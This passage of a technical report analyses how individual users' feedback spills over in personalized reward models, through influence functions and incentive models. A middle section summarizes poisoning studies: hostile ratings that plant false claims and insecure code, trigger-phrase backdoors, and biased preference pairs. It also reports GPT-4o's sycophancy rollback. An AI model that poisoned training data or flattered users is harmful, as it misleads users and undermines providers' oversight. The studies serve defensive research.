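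| Tenth user's report | Tilt of b | Taste the model assigns to each of the other nine |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 3.1° | (0.997, 0.055) |
| (1.8, 2.4), the same taste at triple strength | 26.6° | (0.80, 0.40) |
| (0, 2.9) | 0° | (1, 0) |
| (0, 3.1) | 90° | (0, 0) |

When the tenth user reports honestly, the other nine users' scores barely change. When the tenth user exaggerates, the model gives worked examples half as much weight as brevity in the other nine users' scores, even though those users don't care about worked examples. Their personal numbers can't correct this because they change only the length of b, not its direction.

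Exaggeration has a large effect because the matrix weights each report by the square of its length. Tripling a reported taste makes it count nine times as much, so the tenth user supplies half of the matrix's total weight instead of a tenth. A pooled model with the same squared loss would average the ten vectors, and its direction would tilt by 4.8° for the honest report and 12.5° for the tripled one. In this example, the model with a shared direction tilts less than the pooled model when the user with the unusual taste reports it honestly, but more than twice as much when that user exaggerates.

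A tenth user who reports (0, s) has no effect until s reaches 3. The single shared direction can fit either the nine users or the tenth, and it fits whichever has more squared weight (9 for the nine users, s² for the tenth). Just above s = 3, it switches completely to the tenth user. The other nine users' personal numbers are then zero, so the model gives all answers the same score for them.

The effect also depends on how many other users help determine the same direction. With ninety users at (1, 0) instead of nine, the tripled report tilts b by only 2.8°, and a user reporting (0, s) needs s above 9.5 to replace it. But if five of the original nine care only about brevity and the other four only about worked examples, an honest report of (0.6, 0.8) tilts b by 26.6°. When the nine agreed, the tenth user had to exaggerate threefold to produce the same tilt, even though that user was one of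 ten in both cases.

Limiting the personal parameters reduces the effect of exaggeration. Park and colleagues cap the length of every head, which here means keeping each a_i between −1 and 1. The honest tenth user still tilts b by 3.1°, but the tripled report now tilts it by 12.8° instead of 26.6°. A report of (0, s) with s just above 3 tilts b by about 20° instead of replacing it, and s must reach 9 to replace it completely. The limit works only because b has a fixed length. If b could grow, the system could double it, halve every a_i and produce the same scores within the limit.

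Real users compare answers instead of reporting vectors, so they show the strength of a taste by how consistently they choose. Under Bradley-Terry, tripling a score gap of 1 raises the share of choices that go to the favourite from 73% to 95%. A user can therefore exaggerate a taste by always choosing the favourite. If one head fits all of a user's choices perfectly, further fitting keeps making that head longer unless a limit or a penalty stops it.

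### Estimating spillover without retraining

Measuring S(i→j) for every user would take one extra training run per user. Influence functions estimate these values from a single trained model. They come from robust statistics, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) introduced them to deep learning.

Let n be the total number of reports, g_c the gradient of the loss on report c with respect to all the trained weights, shared and personal, and H the Hessian of the average loss, the table of its second derivatives. H records how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in each direction. If report c receives a little extra weight ε in training, the best weights shift by about −εH⁻¹g_c. Removing a report corresponds to ε = −1/n, as *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) explains. Summing over user i's reports and multiplying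 by the gradient of user j's score gap gives

S(i→j) ≈ −(1/n) · ∇gap_jᵀ H⁻¹ Σ_{c from i} g_c

This formula compares gradients as the one for a single training step does, but H⁻¹ adds the effect of everyone else's data. The same gradient moves the weights much further in a direction that few reports inform than in one that many inform, where the loss rises steeply and H⁻¹ shrinks the estimated change.

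The classical theory assumes that the loss has one best set of weights. Shared features with personal heads violate this assumption because rotating both together leaves the loss unchanged, so H has no inverse. Damping, the usual remedy, adds a small constant to the diagonal of H. These rotations also leave the score gaps unchanged, so the ambiguity adds little error to the estimate.

The constructed example has known answers, so it can be used to test the formula. For the honest tenth user, the formula estimates that removal turns b by 3.2°, and the true value is 3.1°. For the tripled report, the estimate is 19.1° and the true value is 26.6°. For the report (0, 3.1), the estimate is zero, but removing the user actually turns b by 90°. The formula misses this because it extrapolates from slight changes in a user's weight, and slightly reducing this user's weight doesn't turn b at all.

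### When one user supplies many reports

*Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) defines group influence as the combined effect of a set of examples on one prediction. One user's reports form such a group, and the formula is less reliable for groups than for single examples. Removing one of the pharmacist's ninety reports may change little because the other eighty-nine make the same point, while removing all ninety could change a lot.

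Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested influence estimates for groups of training examples, using logistic regression on five datasets. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups, many of them made up of similar examples, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training data. The estimates ranked the groups in nearly the same order as actual retraining did, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99, but they usually understated the size of the effect, sometimes by a lot.

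For a group of m identical examples, Koh and colleagues approximate the effect more accurately by dividing the influence estimate by 1 − mh, where h is the share that one example supplies of the data's information about its direction. If the group supplies a tenth of that information, mh is 0.1 and the estimate grows by a factor of about 1.1. If it supplies nine tenths, the factor is 10. The uncorrected estimate is therefore least accurate for a user who supplies nearly all the information about some direction, and that user can also have the most influence.

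They also examined people who had each written part of a dataset of sentence pairs. The number of examples a person wrote, up to 35,000, did not predict that person's influence on the model's test performance. The estimates of each contributor's influence had rank correlations of 0.77 to 0.86 with the real effects. This is the closest of these tests to measuring one user's influence, although the model was a simple classifier with no personal parameters.

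Results are weaker for neural networks. In *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) chose groups of very similar examples and retrained six combinations of dataset and model without them. The standard estimate's rank correlation with the measured effects ranged from strong on handwritten digits to near zero on the harder combinations. They point out that a group's real effect isn't the sum of its members' effects, and that the standard estimate is a sum only because its formula ignores curvature in the quantity it predicts. Adding a term for each pair of examples improved the correlation by up to 0.67. One person's ratings probably resemble one another, so they are more like these groups than like a random sample.

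A sum can also hide conflicting effects. The pharmacist's reports on drug questions might raise the short answer's lead for the student while her reports on other questions lower it, so that the total is near zero. In *Groups Don't Move as One*, Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) propose also measuring the spread of the individual estimates. They find that the summed estimate tends to have a larger error when this spread is larger.

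Influence functions may also estimate the wrong quantity for spillover. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) found that, in neural networks, influence functions fail to predict the effect of retraining but closely match the proximal Bregman response function. Computing this function means starting from the trained model and changing how much the chosen examples count, with penalties for moving the model's outputs or weights from their current values. This resembles editing a finished model to reduce one user's contribution, whereas spillover concerns the model that would have resulted if the user had never contributed.

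### Influence functions on human feedback

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to reward models based on Llama-3 8B in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*. They trained with the Bradley-Terry loss and measured influence on the total loss over a small validation set of trusted comparisons, rather than on one user's score gap. A training report with a high influence score makes the model worse at predicting those comparisons.

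H is far too large to invert for a model of this size, so Min and colleagues used DataInf, an approximation that requires only inner products between gradients. They also compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 reports, the compression took 11.1 hours and computing the influence scores took another 92 seconds. Without compression, DataInf took 28.8 hours.

In their first experiment, they looked for biased ratings. They took 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset and flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers. The validation set held 2,629 comparisons in which people had preferred a short, helpful answer. When a flipped comparison was paired at random with an unflipped one, the flipped one had the higher influence score about 80% of the time. In a second version, they flipped 4.17% of the labels to favour flattering answers, and the figure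 was 71%. Other scoring methods reached about 60%.

The method also found errors that nobody had planted. Human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 comparisons that the method rated most harmful in the original data to be mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 random ones.

The second experiment comes closer to spillover between two users. Two simulated raters, Alice and Bob, judged answers by correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but gave these qualities different weights. Bob's 8,218 comparisons were used to train the reward model, and Alice's 432 served as the validation set. The influence scores showed which of Bob's comparisons helped or hurt predictions of Alice's choices. When Min and colleagues used these influence scores to adjust Bob's weights, his agreement with Alice rose by 15.8 percentage points. However, both raters saw identical scores for each answer's four qualities,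 which real people would not.

The results depend heavily on the validation set. When Min and colleagues took it from a different dataset, the 80% figure for length bias fell to 62%. Estimating the effect on the student would require comparisons that represent the questions he asks, but he has rated only ten answers. DataInf's worst-case error also grows with the square of the number of weights in a layer. Min and colleagues could not check the actual error because exact influence scores take too much computation for a language model.

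Their experiments show that influence scores can rank individual reports in a pooled reward model. They did not sum the scores of all reports from one user among many, include personal parameters, or measure changes in a language model's answers.

Tests on language models are less encouraging. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tried several versions of influence functions, including DataInf, on models with about seven billion weights, and they performed poorly in most settings. The researchers think this is because H⁻¹ is approximated with errors, training stops before the weights have settled, and a change in weights need not produce a matching change in behaviour. Their main tests checked whether the scores identified the training examples that ought to matter, such as the harmful examples behind a harmful answer. They also fine-tuned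 models on only the examples each method ranked most influential and compared their accuracy with that of models trained on the full data.

*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) validated its influence scores at a much smaller scale, using a language model with 67 million weights and training 270 models with different groups of data removed. It cautions that this validation doesn't mean the scores predict how large the effect of retraining will be. For a personalized model, influence scores could at most help choose a few users whose reports seem to affect other users most. Retraining without each of these users' reports in turn would then show how much the answers other users get change.

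## How far a few users' feedback has moved shared models in experiments

Researchers have planted hostile feedback in training data and measured how the model's answers changed. None of these language models had personal parameters, so every user would have received answers from the same altered weights. The results show how far a small amount of feedback can move the shared weights when there are no personal parameters to absorb some of the change.

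### A simulated user who can only write prompts and rate answers

The experiment in *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) most closely resembles an ordinary chat product. The simulated user can write prompts and rate the model's answers up or down, but can't edit an answer or insert one into the training data. To plant a false claim, the user must therefore first get the model to produce it. When the researchers tested whether this was feasible, GPT-5 produced the wanted text in 43% of attempts, and two open models with seven billion weights did so in 47% and 68%.

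They then trained one of these open models, Zephyr-7B, on 2,000 rated answers. The hostile user supplied 200 of them, and the rest came from a public dataset that stood in for everyone else's feedback. Most of the training used KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad. The table gives the share of test answers in which the model produced or chose the planted content.

| Planted content | Question format | Method | Hostile reports | Planted answers |
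|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animals | Two options | KTO | 200 of 2,000 | 5% before; 51% or 65% after, depending on the hostile prompts |
| Invented animals | Two options | DPO | 200 of 2,000 | 11% |
| Invented animals | Open | DPO | 200 of 2,000 | 5% |
| Invented animals, false news | Open | KTO | 10–40% of 1,000 to 5,000 | Model fell back on its earlier answers |
| Preliminary larger run | Open | KTO | 5,000 of 10,000 | 16% |
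| False financial news | Two options | KTO | 200 of 2,000 | 34% before; 81% after |
| False financial news | Two options | KTO | 100 alongside 10,000 ordinary | 73% |
| Insecure code | Multiple choice | KTO | 200 of 2,000 | 53% |
| Insecure code | Open | KTO | 200 of 2,000 | 60% |

Random choice between two options would pick the false claim half the time, so the rise from 5% to 51% means the model had lost its preference for the true statement. The 65% figure shows a moderate preference for the false one. Scores on a short test of general knowledge hardly moved, so a provider that checked only such scores would miss the change.

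The attack mostly failed for invented animals and false news on the open questions, which are closer to what other users would ask. Even when 5,000 of the 10,000 training examples were hostile, far more ratings than a few users would give, only 16% of answers contained the planted content.

KTO can teach a model a new claim. When Hillel and colleagues put the false claims directly into the training data as answers to plain questions, the model stated them in 93% of open answers. The attack's weak step seems to be getting claims to transfer from the contrived prompts the hostile user has to write to the plain questions other people ask.

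In code, by contrast, the planted flaw, which turned off a security check on internet connections, appeared in 60% of the programs the model wrote. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour behaviour it already shows than to override what it has learned. If so, style, which the model can already vary, would be easier to shift than facts.

For the open questions, the researchers also used one-fifth the learning rate and three passes through the data instead of one, because KTO otherwise risked collapsing the model. This difference in training settings may partly explain the gap between the two question formats.

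### The number of hostile reports or their share

In the false-news test, 100 hostile reports still had a large effect among 10,000 ordinary ones. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the attack's success depends mainly on the number of hostile reports and much less on their share of the data. They hypothesize that hostile reports all push the weights in the same direction, while ordinary feedback, which is about other subjects, pushes them in nearly orthogonal directions. Adding ordinary feedback would then reduce the hostile reports' share of the data without cancelling their effect.

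A rough formula shows what this requires. For one pass through the data with step size η,

change in the planted answer's lead ≈ η (N_h · a_h + N_o · a_o)

N_h and N_o are the numbers of hostile and ordinary reports, and a_h and a_o are the average changes in the planted answer's lead from one report of each kind. If a_o is zero, ordinary reports have no effect however many there are. But with 100 hostile and 10,000 ordinary reports, the two terms cancel if the average ordinary report lowers the lead by 1% of the amount that the average hostile report raises it. The 73% result suggests that the actual opposition from ordinary reports was weaker than that.

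The influence formula from the previous section also implies that a user's share of the reports need not determine their effect. The formula divides one user's effect by the total number of reports n and multiplies it by the inverse of the curvature H. If only this user's m reports inform some direction of the weights, H in that direction is proportional to m/n. Its inverse is proportional to n/m, so n cancels. This no longer holds if something else, such as a penalty on large weights, also limits movement in that direction.

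The hypothesis should fail for qualities that everybody rates, such as length or tone. When the pharmacist prefers a short answer and the student prefers a long one, their reports oppose each other directly, and the pooled model reflects each side's share of the comparisons. The share of hostile reports should therefore matter most for these qualities, while their number should matter most on subjects that hardly anyone else rates, such as an invented animal. Hillel and colleagues tested only these rarely rated subjects.

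Experiments on other kinds of training data also suggest that the number of planted examples matters. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They planted documents that taught the model to write gibberish after a certain trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 such documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the planted documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text.

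The researchers also fine-tuned Llama-3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of planted examples needed again changed little when they raised the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

These results support the hypothesis less than they appear to, because using a rare trigger phrase makes the planted and clean data nearly orthogonal. The clean data has no examples of the phrase followed by sensible text, which would counteract the planted examples. Souly and colleagues also used example documents and answers rather than ratings. When they continued training on clean text alone, the planted behaviour slowly faded, so ordinary data can undo some of the effect if it comes later.

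Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *POISONBENCH*, did use preference data. They changed 3% of the comparisons in a public dataset so that the chosen answer mentioned a certain company or political subject whenever the prompt contained a trigger phrase, and trained 22 models, mainly with DPO. They then varied the hostile share from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of the frequency of mentions rose roughly in a straight line with the share. For Llama-3 8B and the carmaker Tesla, their fit is

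log(frequency) = 143.37 · share − 7.41

Each additional percentage point of hostile comparisons multiplies how often the model mentions Tesla by about 4.2. It mentions Tesla in 0.06% of answers with no hostile data, 0.25% with 1% hostile data and 4.5% with 3%. For this model and company, Fu and colleagues' fit implies that 0.1% hostile data raises the frequency only from 0.06% to 0.07%. This contradicts their interpretation that even a minimal amount of hostile data can change a model substantially.

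The experiment can't separate the effect of the number of hostile comparisons from the effect of their share, because the dataset stayed the same size and both rose together. The outcome also depended heavily on the model. When 3% of comparisons were hostile, mentions rose by an average of 0.7 percentage points across the four subjects for Yi-1.5-9B and 82 points for Qwen-1.5-14B. Larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less so in others. Hillel and colleagues' figures come from one model with seven billion weights, so they may be a poor guide to other models.

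For most models, mentions changed by less than two percentage points when the prompt lacked the trigger. A spillover test that averages over ordinary prompts would miss an effect that depends on a trigger.

### Weak and strong results with preference pairs

Switching from KTO to DPO almost removed the effect in Hillel and colleagues' experiment. With DPO, the planted claim about invented animals appeared in 11% of two-option choices and 5% of open answers. Their wording doesn't make clear whether 11% is the rate itself or the increase over the untrained model, but either way it is far below the 51% to 65% that KTO produced. They call the two methods' effects comparable and conclude that the vulnerability doesn't depend on the loss function, but their results support only the narrower claim that DPO did not remove the effect completely.

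In a DPO experiment in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10% of the pairs rewarded a negative attitude towards AI. Training raised the share of those pairs on which the model preferred the planted answer from 6.5% to 98.7% in one model and from 1.3% to 99.6% in another. This preference carried over only partly to the answers the models wrote to new prompts. The paper offers the possible explanation that DPO can raise the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one without making the chosen answer likely.

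DPO is still vulnerable when an attacker controls more than the ratings. Fu and colleagues, who wrote the chosen answers themselves, got their large effects with DPO. When they compared five preference-training methods on Llama-2 7B, DPO was the most vulnerable on average. *DPOison-VL* (2026) reports about 80% success on one task for a model that reads images and text, when specially crafted pairs made up 8% of the data. The effect persisted through five passes of training. A user who can only rate the model's own answers has much less control over what the pairs contain.

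Most of the personalized designs adapt the scoring network, so evidence on separate reward models is more relevant to them. Earlier work had flipped preference pairs to make a reward model score longer answers higher. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to plant specific content by adding pairs that favoured a positive or negative mention of a company, group or cause. The added pairs were equal to 1–5% of the data. On one dataset, the reward model then scored the planted answer above a good ordinary one 88% of the time, up from 22%.

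In one experiment, a language model first learned to imitate good answers, including planted ones, and then trained for three rounds on those of its own answers that a reward model scored highest. In 18 of 24 combinations of subject and attitude, at least 10% of its final answers mentioned the subject with the intended attitude, and often nearly all did. In five others, 3% or fewer did. A reward model trained on clean data rarely selected answers with these mentions until most of the candidates contained them, which suggests keeping the data for imitation separate from the data for the reward model.

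That experiment used an older model with 11 billion weights, but reward models have also been sensitive to small changes in later work. In *SAFER* (2025), a reward model scored 90 on safety when researchers flipped 0.5% of the preference labels and 78 when they flipped 5%. The researchers chose which labels to flip, so random mistakes by the same number of users would probably do less damage.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that a model trained on rewards a program can verify, such as whether a sum is correct, uses no outside preference labels that an attacker could corrupt. But a program can't check whether the pharmacist likes an answer, so personalization has to rely on users' reports.

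### User ratings and the GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, user ratings contributed to a visible change in a deployed model. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update after the model became sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, the 25 April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT and also changed how the model used memory and fresher data.

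OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have caused the problem. The company says it believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check (same post, quoted in Willison (2025) and Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*). In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

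This came from very many users' ratings, and OpenAI did not attribute it to any one person or to hostile users. A limit on each user's influence wouldn't have prevented it, as with the honest majority in the previous section. The case does confirm that a major provider has trained shared weights on ordinary users' ratings, which Hillel and colleagues' attack depends on.

Feedback could also influence which model everyone received, even if it never changed a weight directly. Before releasing models, OpenAI tried promising ones on a small number of users and looked at total ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage.

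Some feedback in such logs rewards behaviour that a provider would want to prevent. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes a real user who responded positively after getting a model to break its safety rules. Training that treats every positive signal as approval would reinforce the rule-breaking answer.

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would weigh long-term satisfaction more heavily and add more personalization features. Its posts describe practice in spring 2025, and they don't show how OpenAI or other providers use ratings to train shared weights in 2026.

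### What personal parameters should change

Searches of preprints found no experiment that changes one user's reports in a personalized reward model and then measures other users' scores. The training formulas and some related experiments can still indicate the direction of the effect.

Personal heads should usually reduce spillover on matters of taste. Suppose a user always chooses the longer answer, the shared features already include length, and the two answers differ by 1 on that feature. If the other users in a pooled model are evenly divided, the predicted probability that this user chooses the longer answer stays near 0.5. With a weight of 1 on length, each of the user's reports pushes the shared features with a strength of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

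A personal head can learn the user's taste instead. Once it predicts the choice with a probability of 0.95, its weight on length is about 2.9 and the surprise is 0.05, so the push, which is the product of the two, is only 0.15. In this simple case the push never exceeds 0.28. But this calculation covers only one feature and one training step. In the earlier example with ten users, a full fit let one user who exaggerated turn the shared direction a long way. The experiment on handwritten digits in a later section is relevant to the same problem.

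A personal head is less able to learn a false fact. If the shared features are the same for the true and the false statement about an animal, Δψ is zero, and so is the push on the head, (1 − p) · Δψ. No head can then predict the user's choice, so p stays at 0.5. Only the shared weights can learn the difference, and that change affects other users in proportion to how similar their heads are to the reporter's. If the reporter otherwise rates answers much as most people do, personal heads would give the others little protection.

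User embeddings could confine even a false fact to one user, because the network can make its answer depend on who is asking. The closest evidence comes from *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026). In that experiment, a copy of Qwen3-8B with instructions to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to a user called Michael, and the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on those lists. The lists contained no German, and the fine-tuned model never answered in German.

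When the researchers added 100,000 lists that an ordinary copy had written for other users, the model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else 0% of the time. Other users' data strengthened the effect on Michael and confined it to him.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression. In Michael's examples, his name always occurs together with the task of continuing a list, so training can link German to either one, and it favours the task. The other users' examples show the task without German, which leaves the name as the explanation. The share of the behaviour that appears in ordinary conversation with Michael is

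L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p is the number of examples with the name, n_c is the number without it, and q is how alike the two kinds are, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the name, respectively. With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with n_p = 5,000 and q = 1, L is 0.03 when there are no examples from other users and 0.76 when there are 100,000.

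If this carries over to user embeddings, one user's unusual reports should affect others least when many others have given reports on similar prompts. Few others would have rated prompts like the pharmacist's on rare drug combinations, so those ratings could affect other users more. The result may not carry over, because the model learned from example answers rather than ratings and needed about 500 examples with Michael's name, even when clean data was plentiful. Whether the behavior stayed tied to the name also depended on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. In a related experiment with old-fashioned bird names, a model trained with a simpler optimizer still learned a 19th-century persona but no longer tied it to the name.

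In real preference data, the personal part of a model may absorb very little. Eldagla and colleagues found that removing users' personal deviations hardly changed their model's predictions. Even on synthetic data with built-in tastes, their method matched only about half of the users to their own direction. If a model's predictions come almost entirely from the shared part, a few users' reports should affect that part about as much as they affect a pooled model.

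Personalization could increase one user's influence. *One Adapts to Any* proposes giving more weight in shared training to users whose choices the model still predicts badly after adapting to them, including those with unique or inconsistent feedback. This helps people with rare tastes, but a hostile user's feedback may be just as hard to predict and receive the same extra weight.

Recommender systems already predict each user's preferences separately, but this has not made them immune to manipulation. *IndirectAD* (2025) shows on public benchmarks that an attacker who controls a small fraction of the profiles can get a chosen item recommended to other users. The attack used a group of fake profiles rather than one person's, and the tests did not include the fraud detection that real services use.

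For people with no rating history, and so no personal parameters, the experiments on pooled models are the closest guide.

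## Whether personalization removes the reason to misreport

In a pooled model, the pharmacist and the student compete over the same weights, and either can gain by exaggerating. Personal parameters seem to end this competition, because the pharmacist can then get short answers without making the student's answers shorter. The argument that she no longer has any reason to misreport rests on four premises:

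1. She cares only about the answers she receives herself.
2. Her personal parameters can express her taste.
3. Her own reports outweigh whatever pulls her personal parameters toward the shared model.
4. She gains nothing by changing the shared parameters.

If all four conditions hold, a false report hurts only the person who gives it. A user who likes answers of about 50 words but rates as if she wanted 20 will get answers of about 20 words.

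Park and colleagues propose both personalized reward models and a single aggregated one, but they treat strategic misreporting as a problem only for the aggregated model. A later section covers training rules that give users a reason to report honestly, such as Kleine Buening and colleagues' Median-of-MLEs, which *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes as approximately strategyproof.

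The first premise is false for users who want to change other people's answers. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) shows that attackers can pursue this goal even in personalized federated learning. A user who cares only about her own answers can also gain by misreporting if one of the other premises is false.

### Tastes that personal parameters can't express

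Park and colleagues assume what they call realizability, which means that some set of k shared features can reproduce every user's true scores exactly, using a head no longer than B for each user. Some tastes may not fit this assumption. Suppose the pharmacist wants generic drug names instead of brand names, and none of the shared features distinguishes them. As with the false claims about animals in the previous section, no head can express the difference. She can get what she wants only if the shared network learns a new feature, so she has a reason to push the network to learn it as hard as she can.

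The earlier example with ten users and one shared direction shows how much such a user could gain. The tenth user wanted worked examples to count 1.33 times as much as brevity, but no personal number could change the ratio between the two. The table gives the ratio the model uses for this user.

| Strength of the tenth user's report | Weight on examples relative to brevity |
|---|---|
| Honest | 0.055 |
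| Tripled | 0.50 |
| Ten times | 1.22 |
| True taste | 1.33 |

The more this user exaggerates, the closer the model's ranking of answers comes to the user's own. Exaggerating helps the user only because it turns the shared direction. With two shared directions, the model could represent all ten users exactly, and this reason to exaggerate would disappear.

Clustered designs allow even less personalization for each user. If cluster membership is the only personal parameter, users in the same cluster compete to influence the one head they share, as all users do in a pooled model. They may also misreport to get into a cluster they prefer.

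It isn't clear how often real tastes fall outside the shared features. In Eldagla and colleagues' tests on real preference data, personal deviations hardly helped, but this could be either because users had similar tastes or because the shared features didn't capture how their tastes differed.

### The pull toward the shared value

When the personal parameters can express every taste but each user has given only a few reports, designers usually pull the parameters toward a shared value to avoid fitting noise. VPL, for example, does this with a prior.

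A toy model shows what this does to a user's incentives. Each user's taste is one number, say a preference for short answers. User i reports the value x_i, and the system learns a personal value θ_i and a shared value ρ by minimizing

Σ_i [ n(θ_i − x_i)² + λ(θ_i − ρ)² ]

The weight n grows with the number of reports each user gives, and λ sets the strength of the pull. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

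ρ = mean of all x_i

θ_i = (n·x_i + λρ) / (n + λ)

In an example with ten users and n = λ = 1, the pharmacist's ideal is 1 and everyone else's is 0. If all of them report honestly, ρ is 0.10 and the pharmacist gets (1 + 0.10)/2 = 0.55. If the others still report 0, she gets 0.55 times whatever she reports, so a report of about 1.82 gives her the ideal value of 1. That report also raises ρ from 0.10 to 0.18 and the other users' personal values from 0.05 to 0.09.

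If these values are score gaps under Bradley-Terry, reporting 1.82 instead of 1 means choosing the short answer 86% of the time instead of 73%. The pharmacist can therefore exaggerate by sometimes picking the short answer when she liked the long one better.

The next table varies the ratio of n to λ. The top row shows a pooled model, where the pull is so strong that every user gets ρ.

| n/λ | Her value if honest | Her best report | ρ after her best report | Each other user's value, before and after |
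|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pooled) | 0.10 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.10 → 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 5.5 | 0.55 | 0.09 → 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 1.82 | 0.18 | 0.05 → 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 1.09 | 0.11 | 0.009 → 0.010 |

Personalization reduces both the amount of exaggeration that serves a user best and the harm that exaggeration does to others. With ten times as much data as pull, her best report is only 1.09, and the gain from exaggerating is probably too small to motivate her to misreport.

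Users who rate rarely have the most reason to exaggerate. If λ is 10 and each rating adds 1 to a user's n, the pharmacist's 90 ratings determine 90% of her personal value, while the student's 10 ratings determine only half of his. Adding users wouldn't raise his share, just as it doesn't remove the error in a user's head in Park and colleagues' bound. He could raise his n by rating more answers honestly, but exaggerating takes less effort.

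The pull toward ρ is meant to reduce the effect of noise, and the pharmacist can exaggerate without losing that benefit. If her reports contain random error of a fixed size, she can add a constant to them that removes the bias toward ρ and leaves the random error in θ_i unchanged.

A rating scale with a maximum prevents only some exaggeration. If no report can exceed 1, the pharmacist can't get more than 0.55. But a user with an ideal of 0.5, who gets 0.275 by reporting honestly, can report 0.91 and get 0.5. The maximum stops users with the most extreme tastes from exaggerating, and they also lose the most from the pull. Moderate users can still exaggerate.

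### The motive without the spillover

In the toy model, the pharmacist exaggerates to correct her own value, and the change in ρ is a side effect. If the provider freezes ρ at 0.10, her best report rises from 1.82 to 1.90, because she can no longer benefit from moving ρ. Her exaggeration then affects nobody else. The fourth premise therefore isn't enough by itself, because she can gain by misreporting even when she can't change the shared part at all.

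Adding users has a similar effect. With n = λ = 1 and a million users, her best report is about 2, slightly more than with ten users, and her exaggeration moves every other user's value by only half a millionth. But many users may have the same motive. If a tenth of the million have an ideal of 1 and exaggerate independently, the best report for each is again 1.82, and ρ again rises from 0.10 to 0.18.

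If everyone compensates, including the users at 0, each report becomes

x_i = t_i + (λ/n)(t_i − ρ)

where t_i is the user's true ideal. Each user overstates the distance between that ideal and the shared value. With n = λ = 1, the pharmacist reports 1.90 and each of the other nine reports −0.10. The average is 0.10, the same as under honest reporting. All ten users get exactly their ideals, and a new user, who starts with ρ, gets the same answers as if everyone had been honest.

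The reported tastes are now 2.0 apart, although the true ones differ by only 1.0. Suppose the provider sees this large disagreement and halves the pull in response. With λ = 0.5, the pharmacist's old report of 1.90 gives her a value of 1.3, so her answers become shorter than she wants. Inflated reports can do more damage in a system that also learns shared features, as the ten-user example showed.

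The result is also less benign if only some people compensate by exaggerating their feedback. Users who have worked out how the system responds get the answers they want, while honest users and newcomers get answers shifted toward the exaggerators' taste.

### How people treat personalized recommendations

In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested directly whether people adjust their feedback when it shapes their own recommendations. They built a music player and ran a randomized experiment with 750 people. They told half the participants to expect personalized recommendations at the end, and the other half only that the study would use their behaviour to learn about people's music preferences. After a warm-up session, each participant read one of three descriptions of how the algorithm learned and then listened to more songs.

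Participants who read that the algorithm mainly used likes and dislikes clicked those buttons 1.9 times as often as those who read that it mainly used listening time. Almost every measure of behavior also differed between people who expected recommendations and people who didn't. Extra likes can be honest, since people may simply put more effort into the signal they think the algorithm mainly uses. The experiment shows that people adapt to what they believe about the algorithm, but it doesn't show how many misreported.

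The survey that followed is better evidence of misreporting, although it relies on self-reports. Nearly half of respondents said they adapted their behaviour on the platforms they use. Some ignored content they liked because they didn't want too much of it later. Others kept several accounts for different moods.

A user who ignores a song they like is understating their preference, whereas the toy model predicts exaggeration. Users have reason to understate when a system generalizes too far from their feedback. The pharmacist might like a two-line answer to a dosage question but withhold her upvote because she expects the assistant to shorten everything. Her personal parameters can't represent a preference for short answers to dosage questions only, so an honest upvote would make other answers shorter than she wants.

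Cen and colleagues also cite theoretical work by Haupt and colleagues (2023) in which strategic users emphasize how they differ from other users' profiles. The toy model shows the same pattern, because everyone moves away from ρ. Cen and colleagues conclude that behaviour recorded under one algorithm may not represent how people would behave under another. The pharmacist's report of 1.90 is a small example, because it was right for one strength of pull and wrong for another.

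### Federated clients who want only their own accuracy

Formal work on federated learning shows that selfish clients can gain by exaggerating even if they don't want to harm anyone. In *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues (2024) mainly study clients who care only about how well the final model fits their own data. In each round, the server averages the clients' gradients and takes one step.

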